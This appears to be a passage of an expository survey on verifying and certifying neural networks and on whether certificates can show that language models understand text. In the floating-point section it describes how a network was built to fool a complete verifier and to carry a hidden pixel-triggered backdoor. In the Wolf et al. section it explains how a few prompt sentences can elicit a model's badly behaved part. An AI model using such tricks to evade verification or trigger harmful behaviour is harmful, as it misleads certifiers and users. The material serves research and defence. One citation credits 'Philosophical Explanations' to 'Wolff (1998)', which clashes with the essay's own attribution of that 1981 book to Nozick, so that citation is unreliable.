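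NP-completeness concerns the worst case over all networks, so a particular network may still be easy to verify. *Reluplex* may have to split a problem into "on" and "off" cases to guarantee an answer, but *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) points out that many problems need no splitting. The result also doesn't apply to incomplete verifiers, which avoid the difficulty by sometimes returning "not certified", or to prompt sampling, which isn't meant to rule out every failure.

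### Transformers and texts of any length

Exact verification is harder still for transformers because they can read texts of different lengths. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether an algorithm can decide if an encoder accepts at least one text. If "accept" means letting a forbidden text through, a finding that the encoder accepts none is a worst-case certificate over all texts.

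| Length of text | Encoder | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Hardmax attention, exact arithmetic | Undecidable |
| Unlimited | Hardmax attention, precision that grows with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable |
| At most $n$ tokens | Any class that includes the exact hardmax encoders | NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete |
| Unlimited | Fixed number of bits, periodic position codes, softmax or hardmax | Decidable, in NEXPTIME |
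| Unlimited | Fixed number of bits, arbitrary embeddings | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |

Whether an encoder with hardmax attention accepts at least one text is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every such encoder, however long it runs. Hardmax attention puts all its weight on the highest-scoring tokens, while softmax spreads it over all of them. The proof uses the problem of covering a grid with tiles whose edges must match. For any set of tiles, a four-layer encoder can be built that accepts a text if it lists a valid tiling row by row, and rejects it otherwise. An algorithm that could decide whether such an encoder accepts any text could also decide whether an arbitrary set of tiles has a valid tiling, which is known to be impossible.

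If texts are limited to $n$ tokens, a verifier could in principle try them all, but a vocabulary of 50,000 gives about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens. The problem is NP-complete if we measure running time against $n$ itself, and NEXPTIME-complete if we measure it against the number of digits in $n$. NEXPTIME is a larger class than NP and allows exponential time for checking a solution. Its hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP.

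Real models have a context limit and use a fixed number of bits, so undecidability isn't the practical obstacle. Sälzer and colleagues note that their hardness proofs rely on hardmax, and that hardness remains an open question for softmax, which language models use. The theorems also don't rule out incomplete verifiers, or complete ones that succeed on useful cases.

In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) verify programs in C-RASP, a small language that describes what transformers can compute by counting symbols, such as whether the brackets in a text balance. The verification problem is undecidable, but they had success translating each program into a language for embedded systems and passing it to an existing model checker. Learning and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds in total for each benchmark. These programs are readable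 substitutes for transformers, so the proofs don't cover a trained network's weights.

### Smoothing in many dimensions

Randomized smoothing avoids these hardness results, but its guarantee can shrink as the number of inputs grows. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied systems that add independent noise with the same distribution to each of $d$ numbers. For a change measured in the $\ell_p$ norm with $p > 2$, they proved for a broad class of such noise that the largest certifiable radius falls at least as fast as

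$$\frac{1}{d^{\,1/2 - 1/p}}$$

If every number may change by up to $r$, which is the case $p = \infty$, the radius falls as $1/\sqrt d$, because changing all $d$ numbers by $r$ moves the input a distance of $r\sqrt d$. In the earlier example with Gaussian noise, the certificate covered a distance of 0.64. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so each may change by only about 0.0017, less than half of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Other noise distributions don't help much, because Gaussian noise is within a constant factor of the best in a wide family of distributions.

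For the $\ell_2$ norm (ordinary distance), *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper limit of $5R/\sqrt d$ on the certified radius, where $d$ is the dimension and $R$ is the radius of a ball that contains roughly the winning label's share of the noise. The typical length of Gaussian noise is $\sigma\sqrt d$, so $R$ also grows with $d$, and the limit stays near $5\sigma$. The paper's conclusion that the certified radius shrinks as $d$ grows therefore holds only if the classifier can't tolerate more total noise in higher dimensions.

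These theorems matter for text when noise is added to the embeddings. A 100-token prompt with 4,096 embedding coordinates per token has 409,600 coordinates in total, so a Euclidean distance of 0.64 allows a change of 0.001 in each. The theorems don't apply to masking, where certificates are measured in changed words. Keeping 10 of 100 words unmasked can certify up to six changed words, the same number as keeping 5 of 50.

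*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reduces the dimension of the input before adding noise. It discards directions that attackers can exploit but in which ordinary data hardly vary. A similar step for text would have to keep rare words that change the meaning, such as "not".

### Can some prompt always cause bad behaviour?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a limit on what training can achieve when prompts may be long. They summarise it as follows: if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt can trigger it, and longer prompts can make it more likely. The theorem itself needs stronger assumptions. It treats the model's distribution over texts as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

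$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

The bad part must keep behaving badly after every possible prompt, with an average score of at most $\gamma < 0$ on a scale from −1 to 1. Each further sentence drawn from $P_-$ must also have, on average, a log-probability more than $\beta$ higher under $P_-$ than under $P_+$, so that $P_-$ remains distinguishable from $P_+$.

Each such sentence in the prompt multiplies the odds in favour of the bad part by about $e^\beta$. Some prompt of

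$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

sentences therefore brings the model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$. For Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate $\ln(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30 and $\beta$ at 5 to 20. With values of 20 and 5, and $\epsilon = 0.1$, five sentences are enough, although the bad part starts with a weight of only about one in 500 million. Training that made this weight a thousand times smaller would add only one or two sentences. Choosing the best of 100 responses would add about one.

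A test of the theory used sentences from a copy of Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned to be disagreeable, as prompts for the original chat model. The chat model began to behave like the copy after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicts. But the copy only stands in for a part of the original model, and nobody knows how to extract that part.

A non-zero probability is a weak condition, since softmax gives every response some probability. The result depends mainly on the bad part persisting. If a model's bad responses are isolated mistakes that it corrects in the next sentence, it may have no persistent bad part, and the theorem would not apply to it. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is only one way to describe a model, and that scoring single sentences misses harm that depends on a whole response.

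The theorem doesn't rule out certificates. A worst-case certificate for three changed words covers a limited set of prompts, which may not include the one that triggers the behaviour. The theorem also applies to a model that answers directly. VALID can reject the model's response, so VALID's bounds still hold for every prompt.

### Spreading a proof over several processors

Standard verifiers are limited by the memory of a single graphics processor, which must hold both a network's weights and its linear bounds. Better hardware can relieve this practical limit. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two techniques from the training of large models to spread the load over two processors.

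Tensor parallelism splits both the weights and the calculation of the bounds across processors. On a very wide network with one hidden layer, it cut peak memory per processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. To limit communication between processors, the program uses interval bounds for some inner layers, so the results remain sound but get much looser with depth. The output bounds were off by more than 700 in the deepest network tested.

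Fully sharded data parallelism splits only the stored weights across processors and reassembles each layer's weights just before use. The bounds were bit-for-bit identical to those from one processor, and peak memory fell by 34 to 39% on wide networks.

Neither technique removes the main bottleneck in exact verification. The verifier adjusts the slope of the lower bound for each ReLU and stores separate slopes for every case it is working on. For one network that classifies handwritten digits, these slopes took about 1.5 gigabytes, a thousand times as much as the weights. Splitting that network's weights increased memory use by about 4 megabytes per processor. A vision transformer with only 75,000 parameters needed about a gigabyte per processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin propose splitting the slopes next, but more memory would not reduce the worst-case number of cases.

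### The proved model and the running one

Most proofs treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers round after almost every operation. In standard double precision, $10^{20} + 2020 - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $10^{20} - 10^{20} + 2020$ gives 2020. A verifier that adds numbers in a different order from the network can therefore certify something false.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a network around this effect. One neuron calculates $\omega - \omega + 1$, where $\omega$ is larger than $2^{53}$. The running network adds the 1 last and gets 1, but the verifier MIPVerify got 0 and missed a whole region of inputs with a different label. It made this mistake with three solvers in every setting they tried. They also used the trick to give a digit classifier a hidden backdoor that a bright pixel in the top left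 corner activates. Anyone who submits a model for official certification could attempt something similar. Making tiny random changes to the weights defeats this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect that others are possible.

Rounding error can also invalidate certificates for networks that were not built to exploit it. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) took images that MIPVerify had certified as robust, 32 from each of two standard collections. They darkened each image until the verifier could only just certify it, then searched for tiny changes that would alter the label. They ran each network with five routines for the same calculation and found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 tests. The fastest routine had the largest rounding errors and accounted for 32 of the counterexamples.

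CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified none of the darkened digits because its looser bounds could not prove such narrow margins. But Jia and Rinard were able to build a network for which CROWN, too, gave a false certification.

A verifier can allow for rounding error by lowering every lower bound and raising every upper bound. If rounding changes each score by at most $e$, a proved margin above $2e$ ensures that rounding cannot change the prediction. $e$ must cover the exact routine and number format in use, so a faster routine or a new chip may invalidate the proof. Another option is to restrict weights and intermediate values to a coarse grid. Rounding to the grid then removes the small errors, so the verifier and the network agree exactly.

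Quantizing a model after certification causes a larger change, so the developer has to verify the quantized model or prove a limit on how much its scores can differ from the original model's.

Prompt sampling avoids this gap if the evaluator tests the deployed service, because the responses already include the effects of rounding and quantization. Variation between runs at temperature 0 is then one more source of randomness in each draw. However, the server load during the test should resemble normal load, since load affects rounding.

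Numerical error affects tree search more directly, because errors in token probabilities compound. If each token's probability is off by up to 0.1%, the probability of a 32-token response can be off by about 3%, so BEAVER's bounds are certain only for the probabilities the model returned during the search.

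## What a certificate can show about understanding

A certificate describes what a model does on the inputs in its specification, but people often want to know whether the model understands what it reads. Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2024), in *Decoding Intelligence*, an early version of their work on reading certificates, connect the two. They call knowledge comprehension an important aspect of human intelligence, point out that schools and language exams such as TOEFL test it in people, and offer their bounds as guarantees on the same capability in language models. The argument behind this has four steps:

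1. The model answers correctly, and continues to do so when the wording changes.
2. A model that reacted only to the surface of the text could not do this.
3. The model therefore responds to what the text means.
4. A person who did this would understand the text, so the model understands it too.

### Answers that should change

A classifier can give stable answers without any attention to meaning, for example by labelling every text "positive". Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, use such a constant classifier to show that robustness alone is useless, because the classifier also ignores every change that should alter the answer. Certified accuracy only partly solves this problem. The constant classifier scores just 50% on a balanced test set, but it still has a valid certificate for each positive review,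 covering any number of changed words.

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) distinguish neutral changes to an input, which leave the correct answer the same, from changes of meaning, which alter it. A model can therefore fail by changing its answer after a neutral change, or by keeping its answer after a change of meaning. They call the second failure excessive invariance.

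Researchers demonstrated this with an image classifier that can run backwards. Its last layer holds 1,000 class scores and many other numbers that play no part in the classification. They combined the class scores from one picture with the unused numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. A similar attack worked on an ordinary classifier.

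A certified network can still give the wrong label when a small change to an input alters the correct answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied a classifier of handwritten digits with a certified accuracy of 87% when each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered digits by hand within this limit. People gave 88% of the altered images a new label, and the classifier agreed with them on only 12%. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the old label for images that now showed a different digit.

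Tramèr and colleagues also prove that constructing a distance measure that matches the correct labels is as hard as solving the task itself. If, under some measure, every input with the same correct label as $x$ were closer to $x$ than any input with a different label, anyone with one labelled example per class could label every new input perfectly by finding the nearest example. For text, this means that no simple distance between words or embeddings can reliably separate neutral changes from changes of meaning, so someone who knows the correct answers has to do it.

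### Contrast sets

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to test items from ten datasets, usually changing the correct answer. For example, one edit changed a film's "promising" premise and failed execution to a "perfect" premise and a success. A model passes a contrast set only if it gets the original and every edited version right. The table gives percentages for four of the datasets. The first two DROP figures include partial credit.

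| Dataset | Original items | Edited items | Whole set correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP (reading with numbers) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| UD English (sentence structure) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

Members of the team scored 94.3% on the original film-review test and 93.9% on the edited versions, so the edited items were not simply harder. Because the models date from 2020 or earlier, their results illustrate the method better than they represent current systems.

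The paired results on sentence structure suggest that the parser mostly ignored the end of the sentence. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". A parser that looked only at the first four words would treat both sentences alike and get exactly one of them right. The parser got both sentences right in 17.3% of pairs. Given its accuracies of 64.7% and 46.0%, the minimum possible was 10.7%, and independent errors would have given about 30%.

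Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets can expose a failure but can't confirm success, because nobody can label every nearby text. A certificate can cover far more versions of a text if a program generates them along with their correct answers. Gardner and colleagues doubt that programs can do this for ordinary text, since reliably editing a text to change its correct answer usually requires a program that can already do the task. It is easier when the program writes the text from known facts, as in the medical reading certificates.

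### A paired specification for one question

Take the earlier text about two blood pressure drugs, propranolol and amlodipine, which describes only propranolol as unsafe in asthma. The question is "According to the text, which of these drugs should a patient with asthma avoid?", and the options are propranolol, amlodipine, both and neither. The specification has four versions of the text:

| Version | Change of meaning | Correct answer |
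|---|---|---|
| $t_0$ | None | Propranolol |
| $t_1$ | Amlodipine, instead of propranolol, is unsafe in asthma | Amlodipine |
| $t_2$ | Propranolol is unsafe in gout instead of asthma | Neither |
| $t_3$ | Amlodipine is also unsafe in asthma | Both |

Each draw also makes random neutral changes $r$, such as reordering the sentences and options, writing "hypertension" for "high blood pressure", or adding a sentence about an unrelated drug. If $a_j$ is the correct answer for version $t_j$, the certificate states that

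$$\Pr_{r \sim D}\big[M(r(t_j)) = a_j \text{ for } j = 0, 1, 2, 3\big] \ge p$$

A model that always answers "propranolol", whether from habit or medical knowledge, gets a quarter of the individual questions right but never passes a draw. Random guessing passes one draw in 256. The test is also strict on good models. A model that gets each version right 90% of the time, independently, passes only 66% of draws.

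A high certified pass rate is good evidence that a model's answers depend on the relevant facts in texts of this kind. It is weak evidence of any deeper understanding, because a short program that looked for drug names in sentences containing "unsafe" and "asthma" would also pass. That program would fail if the wording were more varied, but a longer program might still pass.

### Knowledge as tracking the truth

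A well-known theory of knowledge has the same two-sided structure. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, abridged from a book of 1981, argues that a person $S$ knows a statement $p$ if four conditions hold:

1. $p$ is true.
2. $S$ believes $p$.
3. If $p$ were false, $S$ would not believe it.
4. If $p$ were true, $S$ would believe it.

Condition 4 goes beyond the first two by covering slightly different situations in which $p$ is still true. When all four conditions hold, the belief "tracks" the truth. Suppose Henry sees a real barn in an area full of papier-mâché copies. He doesn't know that it is a barn, because he would have believed the same of a copy, which violates condition 3. Or suppose newspapers correctly report a dictator's death and then falsely deny it. The one person who misses the denials has a true belief but would have given it up on hearing them, which violates condition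 4.

The paired specification tests both conditions for facts stated in a prompt. Edits that change the meaning test whether the answer would differ if the fact were different, and neutral edits test whether the answer stays the same when the fact does. Nozick considers only situations close to the actual one. In a certificate, the evaluator decides what counts as close by choosing the distribution.

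Facts stored in the weights are harder to test. If the actor Matthew Perry had been born a day later, web pages would have given a different date, and training on those pages would have produced a different model. Condition 3 is therefore a claim about training, and no set of prompts to one finished model can test it. Comparing models trained before and after a real change, such as an election, would give some evidence but would not certify either model.

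Nozick's theory also has known problems. A person who knows that they are reading a book can infer that they are not floating in a tank while scientists fake their experiences. But if they were in the tank, they would still believe that they weren't, so by condition 3 they don't know it. The theory therefore implies that a person can fail to know an obvious consequence of what they know. Wolff (1998), in *Philosophical Explanations*, notes that a person can even know "$p$ and $q$" without knowing $q$, which many philosophers consider absurd enough to refute the theory. Certificates have a similar gap. A model can be right about the last link in a chain of facts and wrong about one in the middle, and the oracle in *Decoding Intelligence* checks only the final answer. An evaluator who wants a guarantee for every step has to certify them all.

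Necessary truths cause another difficulty, since 7 × 8 is 56 in every possible situation. Many philosophers prefer a condition called safety, which requires that the belief could not easily have been false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, safety applies to necessary truths and avoids the problem with consequences. A statistical certificate over many multiplication questions measures something close to safety, because it bounds how often similar answers are wrong. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* applies Nozick's idea to a person's reasons instead, requiring that those reasons wouldn't exist if the belief were false. To test this in a model, an evaluator would have to find out what its answer is based on.

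### Definitions that a certificate could test

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, adapt five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. They count a model as believing a statement if its confidence in the statement is high compared with the alternatives. The definition they attribute to Nozick is justified true belief, although he replaced justification with conditions 3 and 4, so tracking is not among the five.

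| Definition | Requirement | What a certificate could test |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | The model also believes everything that follows, and nothing that contradicts it | A sample of the consequences |
| Predictive accuracy | The belief leads to mostly correct answers on relevant matters | The rate of correct answers on those matters |
| Justified true belief | The model can give a rationale, or training data supports the answer | Whether the stated rationale is correct, but not whether it produced the answer |
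| Intellectual virtue | The model holds the belief only because it aims at the truth | Nothing, from responses alone |
| Knowledge bank | The statement is in the model's store of knowledge | Nothing, until someone finds such a store |

In their test, Llama-3-8B answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. The model therefore doesn't know that platypuses are mammals under the strict true-belief definition, but it does under the predictive definition, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is nearly always right.

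A statistical certificate best fits a definition of knowledge as predictive accuracy, but in a survey of 105 people, about half of them philosophers, 60% of the philosophers disagreed with that definition. 62% of them agreed with a definition based on intellectual virtue, which can't be tested from a model's responses alone. When asked whether language models currently know anything, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, compared with 31% and 34% of the computer scientists.

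### Potemkin understanding

Inferring a person's understanding from their exam results relies on an assumption about how people go wrong. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) state this assumption formally in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. An interpretation $f$ of a concept labels every relevant text as a valid or invalid use of that concept, and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that no person can answer correctly without having $f^*$. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will also define it wrongly, so asking for a definition exposes the mistake.

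A model may make mistakes that no person would. Mancoridis and colleagues say a model has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone questions correctly but its interpretation differs from $f^*$ elsewhere. For instance, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then recognised that its own words didn't rhyme.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example of it, and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. Their reported failure rate at recognising examples is 0.55, on a scale where 1 is random guessing (wrong half the time), so they were wrong about 27.5% of the time.

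In a second test, models judged examples they had written themselves. With the same scaling undone, GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and o3-mini in about 1.5%. In a third test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered the new questions and graded the answers. The grade differed from the expected one about 31% of the time.

These results are good evidence that, in models from 2024 and early 2025, defining a concept correctly did not predict using it correctly. They are weaker evidence that the errors are unlike human ones. Under the formal definition, a single wrong answer makes $f$ differ from $f^*$, so even a slip counts as a misunderstanding. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such errors, but they don't report scores for people on the same tasks.

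Success on a random sample still predicts success on other questions from the same distribution, as Mancoridis and colleagues note, so potemkins don't invalidate statistical certificates. They cast doubt on the fourth step of the argument, which assumes that a test of understanding in people also tests it in models. A certificate for definitions would have looked reassuring for these seven models but would not have shown their failures to use the concepts they defined. A better specification would draw a concept at random and count a success only if the model defines it, recognises new examples, produces an example and corrects a faulty one.

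### Whether the test measures the named ability

Even a broad specification may measure something other than the ability it is named after. Construct validity is the degree to which a test result is evidence about that ability. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78.2% defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of these definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to. A certificate must define its prompts and oracle exactly, but it can be valid without defining "comprehension".

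*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats an ability as a hidden quantity that several tests measure imperfectly. In the simplest model of this kind, the score of model $i$ on test $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \lambda_j \theta_i + e_{ij}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test depends on it, and $e_{ij}$ covers everything else. Tests of one ability should agree with one another, and they should agree less with tests of other abilities. A confidence interval limits the error in $s_{ij}$, but narrowing it reveals nothing about $\lambda_j$.

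An evaluator could check the reading certificates by certifying many models on several distributions, some with generated texts and others with real documents or free-form answers. Another distribution would test only whether a model can follow the answer format. Bean and colleagues recommend such separate tests of incidental skills. If the reading results ranked the models in nearly the same order as the format test, the certificates would mostly be measuring how well models follow the format. This concern is realistic because letting one model reason before answering raised its certified bounds in LLMCert-C by about 11 points.

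### Understanding as a reliable ability

A defender of certificates can reply that understanding is just a broad and reliable ability. Mancoridis and colleagues' definition is close to this view, since it equates understanding with giving the correct verdict on every relevant text and doesn't mention what happens inside the model. On this view, potemkins show that a test was too narrow, and the remedy is a wider test.

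The reply works only if the specification covers many uses of a concept, includes changes of meaning, and uses material that the model can't have memorised. People other than the developer should write some of the distributions. The required success rate also has to be high, and people's scores on the same prompts would be a sensible standard. Even then, sampling can establish only that errors are rare on the texts the programs can generate, not that the model is right about every relevant text.

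A high success rate on a large distribution implies that a language model uses some procedure more general than looking up stored answers. Some of the reading specifications contain quadrillions of questions, and a model with eight billion weights can't store a separate answer to each. This weakens the objection that a giant table of answers would pass any such test without understanding anything. But the certificate doesn't identify the model's procedure, which could be a shortcut that happens to work on generated prompts.

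### Short proofs as a test of explanations

People must understand the model to identify the procedure. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it uses. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns such explanations into certificates and uses the certificates to grade the explanations.

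Their proofs give a lower bound $b$ on a model's average accuracy over a distribution, and the bound holds with certainty rather than at a confidence level. The first part of each proof is a mathematical argument that a certain program, given the weights of any model of this type, returns a number no higher than that model's accuracy. The second part is a run of the program on the actual weights. The researchers measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in this run.

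The researchers trained 151 models, each with one attention layer, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. The explanation is that each model gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. For the input 30, 30, 30, 31, the weight on 31 is therefore about 53%, slightly more than on the three 30s together.

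The table shows average results for three proofs. "Unexplained dimensions" is the number of values the explanation leaves open. Treating the model as a black box leaves open 64 scores for each of 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion values.

| Proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion | 99.9% |
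| Separate the model's three internal paths and check each | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |

A proof that is short and gives a bound close to the model's true accuracy has to replace most of the checking with correct statements about how the model works. Either property alone reveals little about an explanation. Running the model on every input gives an exact result without any insight, and proving that accuracy is at least zero takes no work. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs left fewer dimensions unexplained. They also found suggestive evidence that when explanations are more faithful, the accuracy bound drops less as proofs get shorter.

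The drop to 70.2% reflects a gap in the explanation, which treats some parts of the weights as noise. The proof must assume that these noise terms combine in the worst possible way. In practice they are small and mostly harmless, but the worst-case errors compound from one component to the next, much as interval bounds do. This is a serious obstacle for language models, which have many more components and much less complete explanations.

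*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a general way to grade causal explanations of networks. Tighter bounds indicate a more accurate explanation, and shorter proofs indicate a simpler one. The paper cites follow-up work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). A good compact proof would show that a network isn't relying on a table of stored answers or a known shortcut, but it would not settle whether a network that attends to the largest number and copies it understands what a maximum is.

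### From a success rate to "understands"

The table lists claims about a model, roughly from weakest to strongest, and the certificate each would need. The published reading certificates support the first claim but not the claim about following the text, because they don't cover whether the answer changes when the facts change.

| Claim | Certificate needed | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Answers prompts from this distribution correctly at this rate | Statistical certificate, with a limit on the oracle's errors | Any model that accepts prompts |
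| Answers this question correctly under every listed rewording | Worst-case certificate that includes correctness | Short lists for any model with reproducible outputs, long lists only for small classifiers |
| Follows the facts in the text | Paired specification with changes of wording and meaning | Any model, for texts that a program can generate |
| Knows this fact, in the predictive sense | Correct answers without supporting text, over many wordings and relevant consequences | Any model, once someone defines the relevant consequences |
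| Can use this concept | Definition, recognition, production and editing, all correct for the same concept | Any model, if the oracle can judge new examples |
| Uses this procedure | Short, tight proof based on an explanation of the weights | Very small models |
| Has stored knowledge that tracks the truth | Guarantee over training runs in which the fact is different | No existing method |
| Understands the subject | If understanding is an ability, certificates for following texts, knowing facts and using concepts, over many independent distributions. Otherwise, also a proof that the model has the right internal process | No existing certificate, and no agreement on the right process |
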